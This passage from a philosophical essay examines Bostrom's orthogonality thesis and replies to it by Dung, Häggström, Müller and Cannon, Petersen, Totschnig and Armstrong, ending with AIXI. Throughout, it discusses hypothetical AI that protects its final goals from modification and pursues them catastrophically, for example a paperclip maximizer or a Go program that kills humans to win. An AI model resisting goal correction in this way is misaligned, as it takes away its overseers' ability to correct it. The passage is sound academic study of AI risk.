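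The system is also hard to picture. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense includes skill at prediction, and a state that lets a system predict what will happen sounds a lot like a belief. Danaher says that he has a hard time imagining an AI without any such states, especially as it is unclear what would count as one. The nearest thing we have may be a chess tablebase, which lists the best move in every position with only a few pieces left on the board. A program that looks up its moves in the list plays these endings perfectly, and nothing in it seems to work like the belief that its rook is in danger. People could also make a list for a version of chess in which the aim is to lose. But making either list requires working through all the positions, and nobody could list every situation that might come up in the real world. The example makes Bostrom's suggestion easier to understand, but does little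 to show that it could be true of a superintelligence.

### Amoralists and sincere judgement

Dung accepts, for the sake of argument, that moral realism and internalism are true and that moral truths can be known, but he denies that a superintelligence would therefore be moral.

His argument starts from a familiar problem for internalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the "amoralist", who is apparently rational and strong-willed and seems to make moral judgements, but is completely indifferent to them. Externalists think such people are possible. Some point to real cases, and Danielle Bromwich (2013) mentions psychopaths and people with depression as the usual examples. Internalists don't usually deny that someone could teach moral philosophy and give excellent advice without caring at all, but they say that such a person isn't *sincerely* judging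 that anything is wrong. Perhaps by "wrong" she only means "what other people call wrong", or perhaps she has never really mastered the word.

On Dung's reading, internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not about how learning about morality will affect anyone. Vegetarians necessarily don't eat meat, but it doesn't follow that someone who learns everything there is to know about vegetarianism will stop eating meat. If they continue, they just aren't a vegetarian. In the same way, a superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies only that it did not sincerely judge that killing is wrong, which, Dung remarks, "is not comforting."

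This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that internalism alone would make a clever machine kind. But if moral judgements are beliefs about objective facts, then Dung's superintelligence lacks the true belief that killing is wrong. That conflicts with premise 1 of the objection, since a superintelligence is supposed to know what can be known. Dung answers that what the agent lacks has nothing to do with its intelligence. It can know everything that would help it pass an ethics exam, and is missing only the motivation that would turn what it says into a genuine judgement. This seems plausible, but it amounts to Bostrom's suggestion that high intelligence need not bring the motivating beliefs, so Dung has given a reason to believe that suggestion but still relies on it.

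The reply also suits some internalists better than others. *Meta-ethics and AI* says that the necessary link between moral judgement and motivation may be "conceptual or metaphysical". Dung has in mind internalists who think the link comes from the meaning of "moral judgement", but Kant thought that grasping the moral law could itself move a rational being. A Kantian will say that the superintelligence would be moved if it really understood the moral law, and that a machine so good at understanding everything else would surely understand this too. Dung can reply that this special kind of understanding needn't come with intelligence, but they then disagree about what intelligence brings, which the definition of a moral judgement won't settle.

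Many internalists hold a weaker view, which Dung calls conditional internalism. On this view, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it if they meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. This allows for a depressed man who believes he owes an apology but can't bring himself to make it. The view does little to support the objection, because a superintelligence might not meet the condition. What counts as a "psychologically normal" machine is unclear, and if the machines people usually build aim to make paperclips, that aim might be normal. If the condition is practical rationality, whether a superintelligence would meet it depends on which kind is meant, instrumental or thick.

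Moral machines would still be possible if externalism were true. *Meta-ethics and AI* points out that an externalist can believe that an AI could commit itself to a course of action based on its own moral judgements, even though those judgements don't motivate it by themselves. It might, for instance, have a desire to do whatever it judges to be right, but someone, such as its designers, would have to give it that desire.

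### Why would it change its goal?

Dung has another reply, which is about what a superintelligence would do with its moral knowledge. He grants that it might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do, and might be perfectly able to reconsider its goals. But he argues that it would have no motive to change them:

1. A superintelligence will deliberately change its final goal only if something motivates it to.
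2. Something can motivate it only by contributing to the goals it already has.
3. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, giving up that goal will almost never lead to more paperclips.
4. So it will almost never give up that goal.

The idea is older than the orthogonality thesis. Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification, and Bostrom's "goal-content integrity" is much the same claim. In Dung's everyday example, if your goal is for your football team to win, losing that goal would make a win less likely, because you might then join the other side.

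Häggström explains how a machine might reason this way. Suppose something prompts the paperclip maximizer to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it still compares the two goals by the number of paperclips, and by that standard it should almost always keep its current goal.

The exceptions follow the same rule. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximizer and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. It promises to make and look after 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer obeys. The maximizer calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Like the machine that made itself trustworthy so that Alice would play Nice, it changes its goal because doing so serves the goal it started with.

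This argument depends on premise 2, which Dung presents as the reasoning of the thesis's defenders and does not argue for separately. The premise is close to the Humean theory of motivation, and closer still to Sinhababu's principle that reasoning can't produce a new desire without an old one. Anyone who thinks beliefs can motivate by themselves will reject it, and the argument begs the question against them. They will say that the machine could come to believe that ecosystems are worth preserving, and that this belief could motivate it even if preserving them didn't lead to more paperclips.

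Häggström noticed the problem in his own version. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a machine with supreme intelligence couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than office supplies. Häggström had answered that if it did, its goal can't have been to maximize paperclips, but must have been something like maximizing paperclips *until a worthier goal turns up*. He later admitted that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that a machine can have simply maximizing paperclips as a stable final goal, and if the Tall Order is true, it can't. Another problem is that the answer would work against any example, because whenever a machine seemed to change its goal, one could say afterwards that its real goal had allowed for the change.

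Another weakness is the word "deliberately" in premise 1. People seldom take up a new concern because they have concluded that it would serve their old ones. A man who has never thought about prisons visits his nephew in one and comes home caring about prisoners. He didn't choose to, and beforehand he might have said he didn't want another concern. If moral beliefs can produce motives in this way, the machine's goal could change without its deciding to change it, so it doesn't matter that it has no reason to. The machine could try to protect its goal by not reading any ethics. But it would have to know which beliefs could change its goal without coming to hold them, and it may need some of the same books to predict what people will do.

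Dung considers the objection that people often reflect on their final goals and change them. He replies that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This doesn't seem very convincing, since people care about music, their friends and the truth for their own sake, and these concerns change over time. He also replies that humans and machines may differ in this respect, and he thinks the way engineers now train AI systems gives some reason to expect this.

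Evidence about human beings wouldn't settle premise 2 anyway, but Joshua May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, clarifies what it would have to show. He points out that many opponents of Hume accept that a desire comes before every normal action. He says the crucial question is whether a desire must also come before every *normative belief*, that is, every belief about what one ought to do. If such a belief can come first and bring a desire with it, then an agent's existing goals don't limit what can move it.

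Whether the machine has a *reason* to change its goal also makes no difference here, because a machine can fail to act on a reason, however good it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers believe in reasons for action that don't depend on an agent's motives in the way others think they must. These philosophers can say that the paperclip maximizer has an excellent reason to give up paperclips, namely that people will die if it doesn't. But Dung is trying to predict what the machine will do, and he says only that it has no *instrumental* reason to give them up.

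### Can the defence do without Hume?

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can deny that moral beliefs must motivate in two ways. Stephen Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, describes externalists as holding that moral judgements motivate only contingently, if the agent has some relevant desire. One could instead hold that moral beliefs motivate by themselves in some minds but not in others. Perhaps the thought "I owe him an apology" is enough to send the accountant next door, as his friend believes, but would not make a machine act. This second view contradicts Hume's theory, but it also contradicts premise 2 of the motivating-belief objection, which is all Bostrom needs.

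The argument about changing goals can then start from the weaker premise that, for every level of intelligence, there could be *some* agent motivated only by the goals it already has. Such an agent could learn every moral truth, and nothing it learned would give it a motive to change its goals. The premise does not imply that humans are like this, or that most machines would be. Chalmers's route planner already fits the description, if it has goals at all.

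So the defence doesn't need Hume's theory of motivation, but it does need very intelligent agents of the kind Hume described to be possible, and those who press the objection doubt that they are. A Kantian may say that a mind can't become a superb reasoner about everything else while remaining unresponsive to reasons about what to aim at. Dung's argument doesn't answer this, because it assumes a superintelligence that wants only paperclips and explains why it would probably stay that way. The defence still needs an argument that such a machine could exist.

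## Intelligence in place of rationality

A Kantian who doubts that a superb reasoner could want only paperclips has a richer idea of reasoning in mind than Bostrom does. Chalmers described the Humean view of value as the claim that a system could be as intelligent and as rational as one likes and still have any values. Bostrom's thesis relates motivation only to intelligence, and he explains that he avoids "rationality" and "reason" because some philosophers use "rationality" for a "normatively thicker" concept. By intelligence he means roughly instrumental rationality, and he leaves open what rationality in the thicker sense requires. A Kantian can therefore call the paperclip maximizer deeply irrational without contradicting Bostrom's thesis.

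Replacing rationality with intelligence separates the thesis from the old dispute more than anything Bostrom says about Hume's theory of motivation. Chalmers had already suspected that a system might be intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense. But the substitution works only if an agent can have any amount of instrumental skill without thick rationality, which several critics doubt.

### Future-Tuesday-Indifference

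Bostrom's example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except for those on a Tuesday. On Monday he would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday, but when Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that he is the one who will suffer.

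Parfit thinks this preference is irrational even though it rests on no mistake. Hume would deny that it is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, saying only that the man isn't necessarily unintelligent, since he could be excellent at prediction and planning while lacking whatever sensitivity to "objective reason" is needed for full rationality.

Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, calls this answer "a dubious definitional game". He argues that Parfit's example works, if at all, because someone very good at prediction and planning couldn't sustain such indifference. It might conflict, for instance, with the man's other desires or with his belief that he will still exist on Tuesday. Danaher says that if those skills don't produce thick rationality, he doesn't know what else Bostrom has in mind.

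He leaves the conflict unexplained, but Petersen (2016) works it out in *Superintelligence as superethical*, using a case from the philosopher Sharon Street. Street's character Hortense has Parfit's indifference, and books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She can foresee that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel. To go through with it she must plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan. Petersen concludes that Hortense in effect changes her final goals twice a week. Bostrom thinks agents have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals from changing, so by his own standard she seems to be instrumentally irrational.

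It isn't clear that Hortense plans badly, though. If the anaesthetic costs £100 and the thugs cost £300, a good planner in her position pays for the anaesthetic, although the thought of the pain doesn't bother her. Street mentions this possibility, and Petersen remarks that Hortense would then behave as the rest of us do, though for different reasons. If the thugs cost only £50, a good planner hires them. A man who gives his car keys to a friend before a party is also planning against his later self, and most people would call him sensible. Hortense has to spend money because her desires conflict, but that is a fault in the desires rather than in her planning.

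Petersen is right that Hortense has a reason to stop her desires from changing, and a machine that could rewrite itself might stop its own from changing. But on Monday she doesn't care about Tuesday's pain, so from her point of view the simplest repair is to make her Tuesday self stop minding it too. She would then feel the knife, but go through with the operation quietly and save £100. Street describes a similar coherent agent, who still feels pain on Tuesdays but is as calm about it as the Buddha. Petersen accepts that such a person could be coherent, but thinks the person is really avoiding distress, which never comes on a Tuesday. Good planning would therefore make Hortense's desires more stable without necessarily making them more like ours.

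The example also has little bearing on the paperclip maximizer. Hortense gets into trouble because her preferences reverse depending on the day, but the maximizer's goal stays the same. Even Petersen doesn't rest his case on coherence alone. He cites Allan Gibbard's reply to Korsgaard that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to cause as much suffering as possible.

### What a definition can show

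Danaher's charge is partly right. Bostrom may use "intelligence" however he likes if he defines it, but a definition can't show that one thing can occur without another. We could define "fitness" as how fast someone runs a mile, without mentioning arteries. It wouldn't follow that someone with badly blocked arteries could run a mile in four minutes. To show that, we would need to find such a runner or argue from how bodies work.

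Bostrom suggests that an agent could be intelligent without having thick rationality because it lacks a separate faculty. This faculty might be part of "rationality proper", or something an agent needs to grasp moral facts fully. Some mental abilities are separable. For example, people with certain brain injuries can no longer recognize faces but can still read and do arithmetic.

Moral sensitivity may be harder to separate. According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) suggested that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other, citing evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, engineers might be unable to leave moral sensitivity out of a capable machine without damaging its other abilities.

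Dung answers that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. This defence differs from Bostrom's because Bostrom's agent lacks an ability, whereas Dung's can reason about morality but lacks a motive to act on its conclusions. A Kantian should find Bostrom's version easier to accept. Kant would doubt that Dung's machine had grasped the moral law, but he did not need to claim that the law would move a being unable to grasp it.

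### Why Bostrom prefers the thin concept

Bostrom focuses on instrumental rationality because he considers it the most relevant concept for working out what different kinds of systems would do. He grants that it can also be important to ask whether their behavior is prudent or morally justified, but he warns that these questions should not blind us to systems that fail such tests and are still very powerful.

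Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, prefer the thick concept. They argue that a machine that takes sophisticated means to pointless ends isn't really intelligent, even if people want those ends. Refusing to call the machine intelligent wouldn't make it less dangerous, but they are concerned with what researchers should try to build. They want machines that respond to good reasons for adopting an end, but they don't ask for autonomy in Kant's sense, because machines may never have the freedom it requires. Their proposal fits Bostrom's thesis better than their definition does, because nobody would have to design machines to respond to good reasons if every capable machine already did.

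Bostrom's practical argument for the thin concept of rationality has a limit, because knowing how good an agent is at finding means doesn't tell us what it will do unless we know something about its ends. Bostrom suggests that we might learn these from what competent designers intended, or from the human brain a machine was copied from. Failing that, we can still predict that the agent will pursue things useful for almost any end. But if great intelligence always brought reasonable goals, thick rationality would be an excellent guide to what a superintelligence would do, because we could ask what it would be reasonable to do. So the thin concept is the better predictor only if an agent can be highly intelligent without having reasonable goals, which the critics doubt.

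### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They state the case like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

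They think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". In Premise 1 the word must mean *general* intelligence, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. In Premise 2 it must mean *instrumental* intelligence, which is close to a definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew from more than 70 others: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

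When the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Similarly, a person could be arbitrarily good at chess and unable to read, but it doesn't follow that a person could be arbitrarily good at everything and unable to read.

The obvious way to repair the argument is to use one sense of "intelligence" throughout, but Müller and Cannon argue that neither sense works. If both premises are about general intelligence, they find premise 2 hard to believe. People can reflect on their goals, and sometimes they change them and act accordingly. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could come to see that there are better ways to spend a life. A machine that outperforms us in nearly every domain should also be able to reflect on its goals and change them.

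If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, premise 1 is doubtful. Programs such as AlphaGo play Go better than any human but threaten no one, because they consider only the board. To be a threat, such a program would have to look beyond the game and realize, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to move to a wider "frame" as a feature of general intelligence. They ask why a machine that had it would stop before realizing that it should reflect on its goals.

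Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI risk suppose that it might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances of winning. They seem to assume that it could not also think that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than its winning at Go. Müller and Cannon can find no principled distinction between these two kinds of thought.

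### Häggström's reply

Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He calls a thought weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether the thought is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. A superintelligence can consider anything that we can, so every thought on the list is at least weakly accessible to it.

Whether the machine would accept these thoughts depends on what they mean. One of them is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, that thought is false, and a highly intelligent machine will reject it.

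Häggström also asks why reflection might not reform a superintelligence. It must be able to reflect on its goals, since humans can. If it revised a goal, it would act on the new one, because he defines a machine's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, and suspects this may depend on its design. But he expects it would rarely revise that goal, because it would judge every alternative by the goal it already had.

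This reply doesn't refute Müller and Cannon's logical point that a thesis about instrumental skill doesn't automatically apply to a being that can do everything humans can do. Anyone who applies it to such a being should explain why. Häggström tries to, but his explanation depends on the goal-preservation argument, which assumes that existing goals are the only source of motivation.

However, they overstate the thesis when they say that it denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. The thesis is about which goals an agent can have, and it allows the agent to reflect on them at length.

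Häggström's case is strongest on widening the frame, because a machine can search the whole world for means without judging its ends. Müller and Cannon's own example of general intelligence shows this. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general sees much more than the soldier does, but in the example she reconsiders only the means to winning the war and never has to ask whether her side ought to win.

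He is less convincing when he says that it makes sense to view *all* intelligence as instrumental because he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of it that would not serve some goal. An ability can serve one goal and also lead to another. For example, a man who learns Italian to sell tractors may come to care more about reading Dante than about his job.

Premise 1 may not require general intelligence. In a footnote, Dung says it is plausible that an AI could overpower humanity by being better than us in some strategically important domains, without being a superintelligence. Such a machine might be excellent at finding weaknesses in computer networks but unable to reason about ethics. Müller and Cannon agree that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. They deny only that superintelligence would be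 the cause, a distinction that matters to the argument they criticize but would not reduce the harm.

### Petersen on learning a final goal

Petersen argues that a capable machine, even one built to make paperclips, would have to reason about its final goal. He asks whether staples would count as paperclips, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that could never hold any paper because the machine had turned all the paper into more paperclips. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

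This seems impossible at first because of what Petersen calls "Hume's dilemma". If the machine adjusts its goal to meet some standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. If it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

He answers that the standard could be overall coherence, which is substantive enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal. His example is Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value good cheer over money. This change could be described as finding a better means to the happiness Scrooge always wanted, or as deciding what his end really is. "Happiness" is too vague for there to be a sharp line between the two.

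Petersen then tries to derive ethics from coherence. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its own future selves. Software can be split and duplicated, so for a machine there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that shares its goals. It will see all of these as its successors in one continuing project, and itself as a successor in a project that its designers began. It will therefore consult the designers' intentions and make paperclips that people can use. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's either, so the machine will look for coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen thinks that doing so plausibly *is* ethical reasoning.

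The step from successors back to designers is the weakest. The machine has an instrumental reason to pass its goal on, because successors who share the goal will carry on the work, but it has no similar reason to adopt its designers' goal. A woman who knows that her parents had her so that someone would inherit the farm may still become a dentist. The designers could build the machine to treat their intentions as evidence about what its goal is, but then it would consult them because of its design, not because of its intelligence. Coherence doesn't require it to consult them either, since it can make a set of conflicting goals coherent by ignoring everyone else's.

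Petersen raises another problem himself. Some goals may not need any learning, such as making as many objects as possible to an exactly specified alloy, shape and range of sizes. He is inclined to doubt that a superintelligence could have such a simple goal, but he admits that if it could, we would "still be in serious trouble".

He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%. He summarizes the argument as five claims that he thinks Bostrom already accepts, plus one of his own about designers' intentions. If the six claims were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82% for there to be a 30% chance that all are true. A reader can therefore find every step fairly convincing and still expect the conclusion to be false. The conclusion is about what superintelligences will probably be like, so it could be true even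 if nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is possible.

### Totschnig on goals and understanding

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, starts from Kant's idea of autonomy as giving oneself the law. Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it can get to its destination without help, but someone else chose the destination. Totschnig thinks that a general AI might well come to choose its own final goal. Defenders of orthogonality often reply that a rational agent will preserve its final goal. He objects that they treat the goal as separate from the agent's understanding of the world, although the goal's meaning and validity depend on that understanding.

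He goes further than Petersen on meaning. Even an exact specification of a paperclip is open to reinterpretation, because scientists define their units in terms of other things, and the theories behind those definitions could be wrong. The metre, for example, is defined by how far light travels in a vacuum in a given fraction of a second. Suppose eighteenth-century chemists had told a machine to collect phlogiston, the substance they believed burning things give off. The machine would behave very differently depending on whether it gave up when it found that phlogiston doesn't exist or tried to work out what the chemists would have wanted if they had known better.

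This is a good reason to doubt that people could control a machine forever by wording its goal carefully. It is a weaker objection to the orthogonality thesis, because the machine's new understanding of its goal might be no closer to morality than the old one. Some goals also seem to depend very little on theories about the world, such as keeping a number in the machine's own memory as high as possible.

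Totschnig is more confident in his argument about validity, which he believes is incontrovertible. He argues that a general AI would understand what goals are, so it would know that a goal gets its force from some value or principle the goal serves. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognized.

This argument relies on two meanings of "goal". The word can mean something that an agent *ought* to pursue, which requires a justification, or whatever the agent in fact pursues, which requires only a cause. A man may know that there is no point in checking the front door a fourth time and still check it. The machine might likewise see that nothing justifies making paperclips and still make them. To conclude that it would stop, Totschnig must assume that any sufficiently intelligent agent cares whether its goals are justified, which Humeans deny.

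The computer scientist Dennis (2020) replied to Totschnig in the same journal with *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*. Dennis agrees that it is hard to imagine something both superintelligent and too rigid to rethink what a paperclip is, but isn't convinced that this proves no such thing could exist. Dennis also rejects, for a non-Kantian reason, the claim that rational agents never change their final goals. No machine can have a perfect model of the world, so a machine might do something that changes its goal without predicting the change.

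Dennis adds that a machine with a fixed final goal could still be very flexible. It might make paperclips as long as this served humanity, and switch to making something else once there were enough. Totschnig would presumably deny that it was fully autonomous, because it could never drop the goal of serving humanity, but Dennis thinks many people would call it autonomous. It would also use a higher value to assess its lower goals, as Totschnig expects a general AI to do, except that people would have given it that value.

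### If friendly machines have to be rational

*What might superintelligences value?*, the 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog, keeps the labels "Humean" and "Kantian" and argues that we can't ignore Kant if we want machines that are *reliably friendly*. It argues that to look after us reliably, a machine would have to understand "from the inside" what it is like to have goals that someone can thwart, or relationships that can go badly. It concludes that the machine would have to be a rational agent, and that if Kant was right, the values of rational agents will converge.

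Superintelligences may not converge on anything good for us. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with any goal. In trying to understand the universe, superintelligences might discover a God or a cosmic purpose to which human beings are irrelevant, and reluctantly disregard us. Our attempt to make them friendly would then have left us worse off than if we had never tried.

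The post uses this case to argue against assuming that Hume was right just because the danger lies in that possibility. The assumption seems safe if trying to make machines friendly can do no harm, but in this case trying does harm by producing a machine that can reason its way out of caring about us.

But the post gives little reason to think that friendliness requires this kind of understanding. A vet can take good care of a tortoise without knowing what it is like to be one. Human lives are more complicated, and a machine without inner understanding might confuse a shallow achievement with a deep one. But it might instead learn the difference from what people say and do, as a biographer does.

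### What a Kantian can still say

The post describes Kantians as believing that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. A commenter objected that the categorical imperative is a purely formal principle and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. The objection is largely fair to the *Groundwork*, where the man who needs a loan may want the money for almost anything, as long as he doesn't make a false promise to get it.

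Müller and Cannon attribute another view to Kant, that higher levels of rationality *or intelligence* bring better moral insight and motivation. But Kant connected morality with reason, not with cleverness. He says in the *Groundwork* that he needs no far-reaching acuteness to see whether he may make the false promise, and that he could see it even with little experience of the world.

Much of what Kantians believe is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis:

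| Kantian claim | Does the thesis contradict it? |
|---|---|
| Some final goals are contrary to reason. | No. A very intelligent agent could have an irrational goal. |
| Reason alone can move an agent to act. | No. It might move some agents and not others that are equally intelligent. |
| A fully rational agent would be moral. | No. A very intelligent agent need not be fully rational. |
| More intelligent agents tend to have better values. | No. A tendency allows exceptions. |
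| Above some level of intelligence, every agent has reasonable goals. | Yes. |

A Kantian could defend the last claim by arguing that reason is a single capacity, so any mind that can apply it to its beliefs can also apply it to its aims. Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't refute this argument. His suggestion about a missing faculty describes how the claim could be false, but it is not evidence that the claim is false.

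Kant comes closest to contradicting Bostrom in the last section of the *Groundwork*, where he says that even the most hardened scoundrel, if he is accustomed to using his reason, wishes he could be honest and kind when he sees examples of such conduct. If every rational being has this wish, no rational being cares only about paperclips. Bostrom can answer that the paperclip maximizer is not a rational being in Kant's sense. A Kantian can accept that answer, but Kant's moral law applies only to rational beings, so the machine would have no duty to spare us. If it killed us, only the people who built it would have done wrong.

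## Armstrong's defence: arguing that such agents can exist and could be built

Bostrom described how a mind could be highly intelligent without having reasonable goals, but gave little evidence that such a mind is possible. Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to provide more. He began with a short post, *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012), on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. Later that year he posted a draft of *General purpose intelligence* there, and readers criticized it at length in the comments. The journal *Analysis and Metaphysics* published the finished paper in 2013.

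In a note at the top of the draft, Armstrong says he is targeting the instinctive belief that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. He would count the paper a success if it made people who believe this argue for it instead of assuming it.

### A narrower question

*General purpose intelligence* calls the orthogonality thesis analogous to Hume's thesis that reason and morality are independent, but narrower, because it is about intelligence and final goals. Of the three Humean claims, the orthogonality thesis is closest to the claim that intelligence does not determine what one values. Armstrong thinks even "intelligence" has too many connotations, and would prefer "efficiency". He cares whether an agent achieves its goals in general situations, not how it does so.

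Armstrong's test for having a goal also depends only on results. An agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals. This test is too broad, since a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it is dropped would count as having the goal of getting there, but Armstrong offers it only as an informal definition.

Armstrong declines to argue about moral realism because philosophers disagree about what it means and no observation can currently settle the matter. He wants to answer a "mainly empirical question" about which motivations people could code into an AI. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to hold back because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently. In the comments on the draft, he said he was avoiding the words "moral realism" because they make philosophers defensive. In the published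 paper, he uses them and explains why he leaves the subject aside.

Most moral realists can accept this, because their view implies nothing about what goals machines can have. But Häggström's Tall Order includes the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover the moral truths and obey them, which is a claim about which machines people could build. Armstrong can't set that claim aside and still conclude that people could build machines with nearly any goal. "Empirical" also overstates the evidence, since the paper reports no experiments and Armstrong describes all his arguments as theoretical.

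### What Armstrong excludes

Armstrong admits that the thesis, taken literally, is false. One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the "Gödel statement" of a more intelligent version of itself. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of proof that can handle basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. If a mind reasons by such a system, there is a true statement that it cannot prove. Becoming more intelligent would not help the agent reach its goal, because the goal would then be to prove the Gödel statement of a still more intelligent version.

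He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to check. He allows impossible goals. For example, an agent could set out to disprove a basic rule of logic. It would soon realize that it had to show that logic is inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

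With these exclusions, his restricted thesis is that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". "Can exist" may mean that such an agent is possible in theory or that people could build one. Armstrong says he has direct evidence for the theoretical claim but has not proved the claim about building. For the claim about building, he defends a weaker version, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. In the draft, he made the bolder claim that if people could build AIs at all, they could build them with more or less any goal.

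*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that the weaker wording is ambiguous. Armstrong probably meant that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but a reader could easily take him to mean that a highly intelligent agent is about as likely to have one goal as another. None of his arguments supports the second reading. Some later writers rely on a much weaker claim than either. For example, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis to say only that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

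### AIXI

Armstrong starts with agents that are possible in theory. His main example is AIXI, a mathematical design by Marcus Hutter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI as sending an action to its environment at each step and receiving an observation and a numerical reward in return. Each action can depend on all the actions, observations and rewards so far.

AIXI makes predictions by a method called Solomonoff induction. As Yudkowsky (2015) explains, this method considers every explanation that a computer could run as a program, gives simpler explanations more weight at the start, and then adjusts the weights according to how well each explanation fits the observations. In a basic version, a program *l* bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ˡ, and programs that contradict the evidence drop out. AIXI then gives each plan the score

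V(plan) = Σ *w*(*q*) R(*q*, plan),

where *w*(*q*) is the share of the weight that belongs to program *q*, and R(*q*, plan) is the total reward that *q* predicts if AIXI follows the plan. It chooses the plan with the highest score.

Suppose that only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, and one is two bits shorter than the other. The shorter program then has four times the weight, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. AIXI must choose between two levers:

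| | Reward predicted by the shorter program | Reward predicted by the longer program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lever | 5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Blue lever | 3 | 10 | 4.4 |

AIXI pulls the blue lever, and it would do the same calculation whatever the reward was for. If people connect it to a device that gives one unit of reward for each paperclip, it will learn that paperclips bring reward and become extremely good at making them. It would make staples instead if the device rewarded those. Armstrong therefore thinks AIXI supports the orthogonality thesis.

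No computer could run AIXI, because its calculations cover infinitely many programs, including some that never finish. A version called AIXItl limits the programs' length and running time, but it would still need an impractical amount of computing power. Armstrong also imagines a vast computer outside the universe that predicts the future from the laws of physics and advises an obedient agent inside the universe.

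### Does AIXI assume what is in dispute?

AIXI's reward comes from outside, and AIXI never considers whether the reward is worth having. It is Chalmers's Humean architecture in its purest form, and a Kantian may object that Armstrong has left out the part of reasoning that would be a problem for his argument.

But an example can have the disputed feature by design. If someone claims that no bridge this long can stand without a central pillar, an engineer can answer with a drawing of a bridge that long with no pillar. A critic then has to argue that the bridge would fall down, not just that the engineer left the pillar out on purpose.

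A real version of AIXI might fail. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* explains that the design assumes a barrier between the reasoner and its world, which only sensory data and actions can cross. A real machine is a physical object inside the world it is learning about. Nothing that happens to AIXI can change how it scores plans, but a real machine's experiences might change its goals.

AIXI can also keep its goal separate from its reasoning because it has unlimited computing power. According to *Orthogonality is expensive*, full generality takes too many resources for real systems, so a clean separation is one end of a trade-off. A mind with limited resources may have to save effort by letting its goals shape how it thinks. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that the orthogonality thesis assumes intelligence and values are absolutely separate, although what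 an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

This doesn't help a Kantian much, because the values that shape a mind need not be good. A mind that developed around a desire for paperclips might know far more about wire than about opera, and still want only paperclips.

### Does a reward signal cover every goal?

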